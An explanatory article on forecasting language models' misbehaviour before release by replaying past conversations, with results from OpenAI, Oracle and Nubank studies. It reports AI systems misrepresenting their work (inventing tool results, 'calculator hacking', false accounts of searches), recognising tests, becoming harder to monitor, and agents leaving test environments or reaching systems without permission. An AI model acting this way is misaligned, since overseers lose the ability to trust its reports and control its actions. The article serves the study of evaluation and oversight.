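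Until enough drones have flown, engineers should calculate the risk ratio for several plausible traffic patterns and publish the range. The comparison between America and Europe suggests that a system that does well against aircraft in level flight could do noticeably worse against delivery drones if they climb and descend at every stop.

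## Forecasting a language model's behaviour from past conversations

A chat with a language model is easier to replay than a flight or a car crash, because the record contains nearly all the information the model had. A developer can give a new model thousands of old conversations, have it write the next answer in each, and count how often it misbehaves before releasing it to the public.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report trying this method, which they call deployment simulation, at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Developers more often test a new model on prompts they expect to cause trouble. These tests can show whether a model gives harmful answers under pressure, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use, where such prompts are rare.

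### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the older model. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and have another language model apply them. The share of answers it flags is the forecast.
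5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the result with the forecast.

The forecast is a rate per answer. If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 answers, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The old record supplies only the questions and the earlier part of each conversation, so the forecast doesn't assume that the new model is at least as good as the old one.

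The simulation stops after one answer, so it doesn't require guessing how the user would have reacted. Guessing how people would have reacted is the main difficulty in replaying crashes. But stopping after one answer means the simulation can't capture a conversation that goes wrong gradually. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

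The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that write out their reasoning before they answer. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as telling a user that work is going on in the background when it isn't. The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, so the forecasts cover only part of the service.

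### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the content categories. Across those nine, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases (92 percent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). When smaller changes are included, the simulation's predictions were correct in 20 of 27 cases and those from the prompts in 16.

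Extremism accounts for half of the prompts' six misses. The prompts drew no extremist answers from any of the models, so the forecast from them was no change, which counted as wrong all three times. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. The simulation's success on extremism is also uncertain, because if each simulation used about 200,000 conversations, its forecasts of around 1 per 100,000 rested on one to three answers.

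Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted 84 percent of the larger changes. This can help a developer decide which problems to look at before a release, but it is little help in estimating how large they will be.

### Predicting the rate itself

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test because Williams and colleagues finalized them before looking at the results. The table gives six of the 20 forecasts, in flagged answers per 100,000.

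| Misbehaviour | Rate of the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate of GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
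| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts would have been useful. The last, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when it had tripled.

For the three newer models together, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

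Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the claim that the simulation would beat those old rates overall. The results did not support it. They scored each forecast by

penalty = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and q the real one. The penalty is lowest when p equals q. The simulation had a lower penalty than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about 66 percent of the time (p = 0.66).

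This score gives common misbehaviours the most weight. The forecast for invented facts was too low by a factor of only 2.5, but it hurt the simulation's score more than the forecast for calculator hacking did. An error in the extremism forecast barely affects the score, although an extremist answer may do more harm than an invented fact. If we weight all categories equally and look only at the ratio between forecast and reality, the two methods are still practically tied, with a typical error of a factor of 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for the old rates.

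The simulation did better when rates changed more, which is when a forecast is most needed. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. A developer who reads a forecast before release doesn't know which group a category will fall into, so a predicted jump could be real or an error in the simulation.

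The simulation also had a lower average penalty than the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this result as confirmation because they had found and corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a mistyped old rate for invented facts, which had made the simulation look better. Both corrections were unfavourable to their own method.

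The researchers registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but replaced them in April after improving the simulation. OpenAI's public summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts simply as pre-registered. It reports a median error of 1.5 times for all the models and says the largest errors can be roughly ten times that.

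### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the test environment doesn't work like the real service. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these two sources of error by also replaying the model on its own conversations.

Suppose a GPT-5.4 misbehaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 answers after release. Replaying the model on conversations from its own release gives a rate of 10 per 100,000. The model and the conversations are the same, so apart from chance, the fourfold shortfall must come from the test environment. Replaying it on GPT-5.2's conversations gives 12. The test environment is the same in both replays, so the 1.2-fold increase comes from the different conversations. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 12 is too low by a factor of 40 / 12, or about 3.3.

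In the real data, the test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues think this was mainly because they generated the answers with different software from the live service, a problem they have since corrected. Differences in tools probably also contributed. Calculator hacking needs a browser, so a test in which the browser behaves differently could easily suppress it. The conversations themselves seem to have changed much less from one model to the next.

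This is fairly good news, since engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But all four models were similar chat systems released within months of each other. Williams and colleagues warn that a sudden change in a model's abilities might shift the conversations much more.

They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changed the model's standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the weekly variation. They suggest using the most recent conversations instead of a sample from several months.

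A developer can also remove some of the environment's error by simulating the old model as well. If the simulation of the old model gives half its real rate, the simulation of the new one may be too low by half too. The developer would then multiply the old model's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates. For harassment, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0 and the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. This gives

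56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4

which is much closer to the real 63.4 than the plain forecast of 36.5. Over the nine content categories for which both simulations are public, the typical error falls from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4, compared with 1.65 for the old rates. Nine categories are too few to prove that this works better in general, and the correction can't help if the environment affects the two models differently.

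### Can the model recognise a replay?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from standard tests as tests, apparently because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests.

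They also measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This happened in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of answers in tests designed to check alignment, but in 0.018 percent of answers in real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

These results come from an easier case than a real forecast, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier answers in the conversations it was replaying. In a real forecast, another model wrote them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that traces of the original model can persist. Six models from three companies judged how test-like one another's real conversations seemed, and the identity of the model that had written a conversation explained 11 percent of the variation.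 The share was still 8 to 11 percent when the judging model rewrote the last part of each conversation, up to nine messages.

The effect is probably smaller between successive models from one company, which tend to write alike. It matters more when outsiders replay ChatGPT conversations with a competitor's model.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by opening files, running programs or searching a network. A single coding task can involve hundreds of steps, each depending on the state of a computer at that moment. Developers usually can't recreate that state exactly, and an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage they want to forecast.

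Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The model that imitated the tools could consult four things:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result when the new agent made the same request
- a copy of the program code as it was at the time
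- a database of past requests and results from other tasks
- network services that it could read but not change

To test the realism, researchers showed another model a real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one as real 11.6 percent of the time. With all four pieces of information, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

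A simulation can look real and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues tested for this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, and the simulated rates were similar to the real ones. They also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but did not compare that forecast with what happened later. The recording of the original run is less useful when the new agent takes a different route, which may well be where new misbehaviour begins.

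### Replaying an investigation

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a simpler replay for agents that diagnose computer failures. Their agent at Oracle records each step, including the tool it used, the result, its reason for the step and its conclusion. In a "mock replay", a new model receives the recorded tool results and draws its own conclusions. Engineers can then compare the new diagnosis with the original.

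In one example, users can't connect to a database. The agent first checks whether the network address works, then finds that one of three machines isn't accepting connections, and finally that this machine ran out of memory. A new model given the same results should reach the same diagnosis. If it doesn't, an engineer can find the step where it went wrong.

Mock replay is safe and takes few resources because the new model never touches a live system. It tests how well a model interprets evidence but not how well the model gathers it, because the record has no results for checks the old agent never ran. For example, if a better model would have looked at memory first, mock replay can't give it credit for taking fewer steps.

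Vispute and Kadam plan to measure how often old and new models agree over 50 incidents, but have not published results yet. Agreement would be an imperfect measure. If the old agent got 10 of 50 diagnoses wrong, a new model that agreed every time would repeat all 10 mistakes. The comparison needs an engineer to establish the true cause of each incident.

An agent's account of its own work may be false. In one case, an agent reported searching one region when its request had named another. One proposed remedy is separate software that logs the agent's requests where the agent can't alter them. The log can confirm what the agent did, but not whether the reasons it gave were the real ones.

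### Simulated customers at a bank

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, chooses between versions of its customer-service agents by simulating conversations rather than replaying old ones (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, *Screen Before You Serve*, 2026). A language model plays a customer who reacts to each answer, and made-up tool results stand in for the bank's systems. This allows whole conversations to develop, but their realism depends on how well the simulated customer imitates a real one.

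Alcobaça and colleagues checked the simulation on four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, using 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each version. Three of their five graders assessed whether the agent did its job, for instance whether it mishandled a replacement card. The other two assessed conciseness. The results below are failure scores averaged over all five graders, so lower is better.

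| Version | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.363 |
| 4 | 0.303 | 0.297 |

The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. It also made version 2 look much worse than it was. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which is weak evidence with four versions, because unrelated scores would give a correlation at least that high about 13 percent of the time. A simpler simulator, in which language models played the customer and the tools with less planning, did much worse and ranked the best version last.

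Combining the graders into one score also mixes correct handling with conciseness. An agent that gave shorter answers but mishandled more cards could keep the same score. A bank would be safer setting a minimum for correct handling and comparing conciseness only among the versions that meet it.

The simulated customers typically wrote 111 words in a conversation, while real customers wrote 19. About a quarter of real customers sent only one message. An agent that needs several messages to understand a problem might therefore do well in the simulation but lose real customers after the first reply.

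Results from live trials were more encouraging. Alcobaça and colleagues used the simulation to develop a new agent that handled a wider range of tasks, then compared it with the old one on real customers. The share of cases that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points, and satisfaction rose sharply. Later they replaced the agent's language model with one that had done well in simulation, and the share rose by another 8.8 points with no clear change in satisfaction.

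These trials show that the chosen agents worked, but they cover only agents that passed the simulation. To find out whether the simulation wrongly rejects good agents, the bank would have to try some of the rejected ones on a few customers. The simulation also doesn't test the bank's real systems, so an agent could pass and still fail because a live database responds slowly or stores a change incorrectly.

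### Old conversations as evidence in safety reports

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, from conversations with GPT-5.5. It compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one to cancel out errors that affect both.

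The report predicts about the same amount of harmful content overall, but finds two statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rises from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers, and bad responses to users with mental health problems fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI used a 10 percent significance level and did not correct for testing several categories at once, so one of the two changes could easily be due to chance.

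The test environment seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where chance matters most. This test measures only one of the two sources of error, since in a real forecast the conversations also change.

OpenAI says that its graders may be imprecise for rare misbehaviours and that both the traffic and the simulation change over time. It also says it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. This is a serious gap, because the check after release distinguishes this method from an ordinary test. OpenAI could close the gap by keeping a copy of each version of the simulation and its graders until it has checked the forecasts.

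In September, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reported that Astra's "monitorability" had decreased, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect through monitoring. If the graders relied on Astra's written reasoning, as those in the study by Williams and colleagues did for dishonest behaviour, they could have missed some misbehaviour, which would explain part of the drop.

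A forecast can come true even if the graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. That adds 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so the two still match. If the misbehaviour really occurs 5 times per 100,000 answers, two thirds of the flags would be false. People would have to check a sample of the flagged answers to discover this, and a sample of the others to find what the grader had missed.

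### Rare disasters, new tools and long tasks

The simulation is of little use for predicting very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, there is a 90 percent chance that it won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. A service with 50 million conversations a day would still average five such failures daily. As with rare situations on the road, the average rate can be good even when these failures occur.

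Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling in the calculation, as engineers do with aircraft encounters. This would help if the old conversations include the kind of situation that triggers the failure, but they can't include a failure that requires a tool the old model didn't have.

The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has similar limits. In the period they studied, Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind in ChatGPT, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Their automated search would have found it before release, but they established this in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common. The search found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. If it reliably detects anything that occurs at least ten times, any new kind occurs in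 at most about 1 in 35,000 answers.

Long tasks are probably the most important gap in forecasts based on past conversations. In several incidents in 2026, agents that worked for long periods with little supervision left their test environments or reached computer systems they had no permission to use. Such an incident can take many steps that each look harmless alone. A replay that adds only the agent's final turn to an old recording will miss an incident that develops over many turns. It will also miss what happens when many agents exchange messages, unless the recordings include that.

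Developers still need deliberately designed tests for these dangers, even though a model may recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues recommend using the simulation alongside such tests, as does OpenAI. Releasing a new tool in stages would also provide conversations for the next simulation.

### Who has the conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to two older OpenAI models. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

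| | Recent private conversations | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the forecast rates | 1.75 times | 2.44 times |

Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. That is accurate enough for a rough warning but not for deciding whether to release a model. The WildChat conversations were with ChatGPT, so they may be less useful for forecasting how other companies' models behave, and they can't represent agents that use tools for hours.

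Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the graders didn't have it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Newer public collections of conversations would help, especially if they included tool use. A developer could also let an outside auditor write the grading instructions and choose how to sample the private conversations. The developer would then grade the sample and return only the counts. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to run the test as agreed, but would no longer rely on the developer's definition of misbehaviour.
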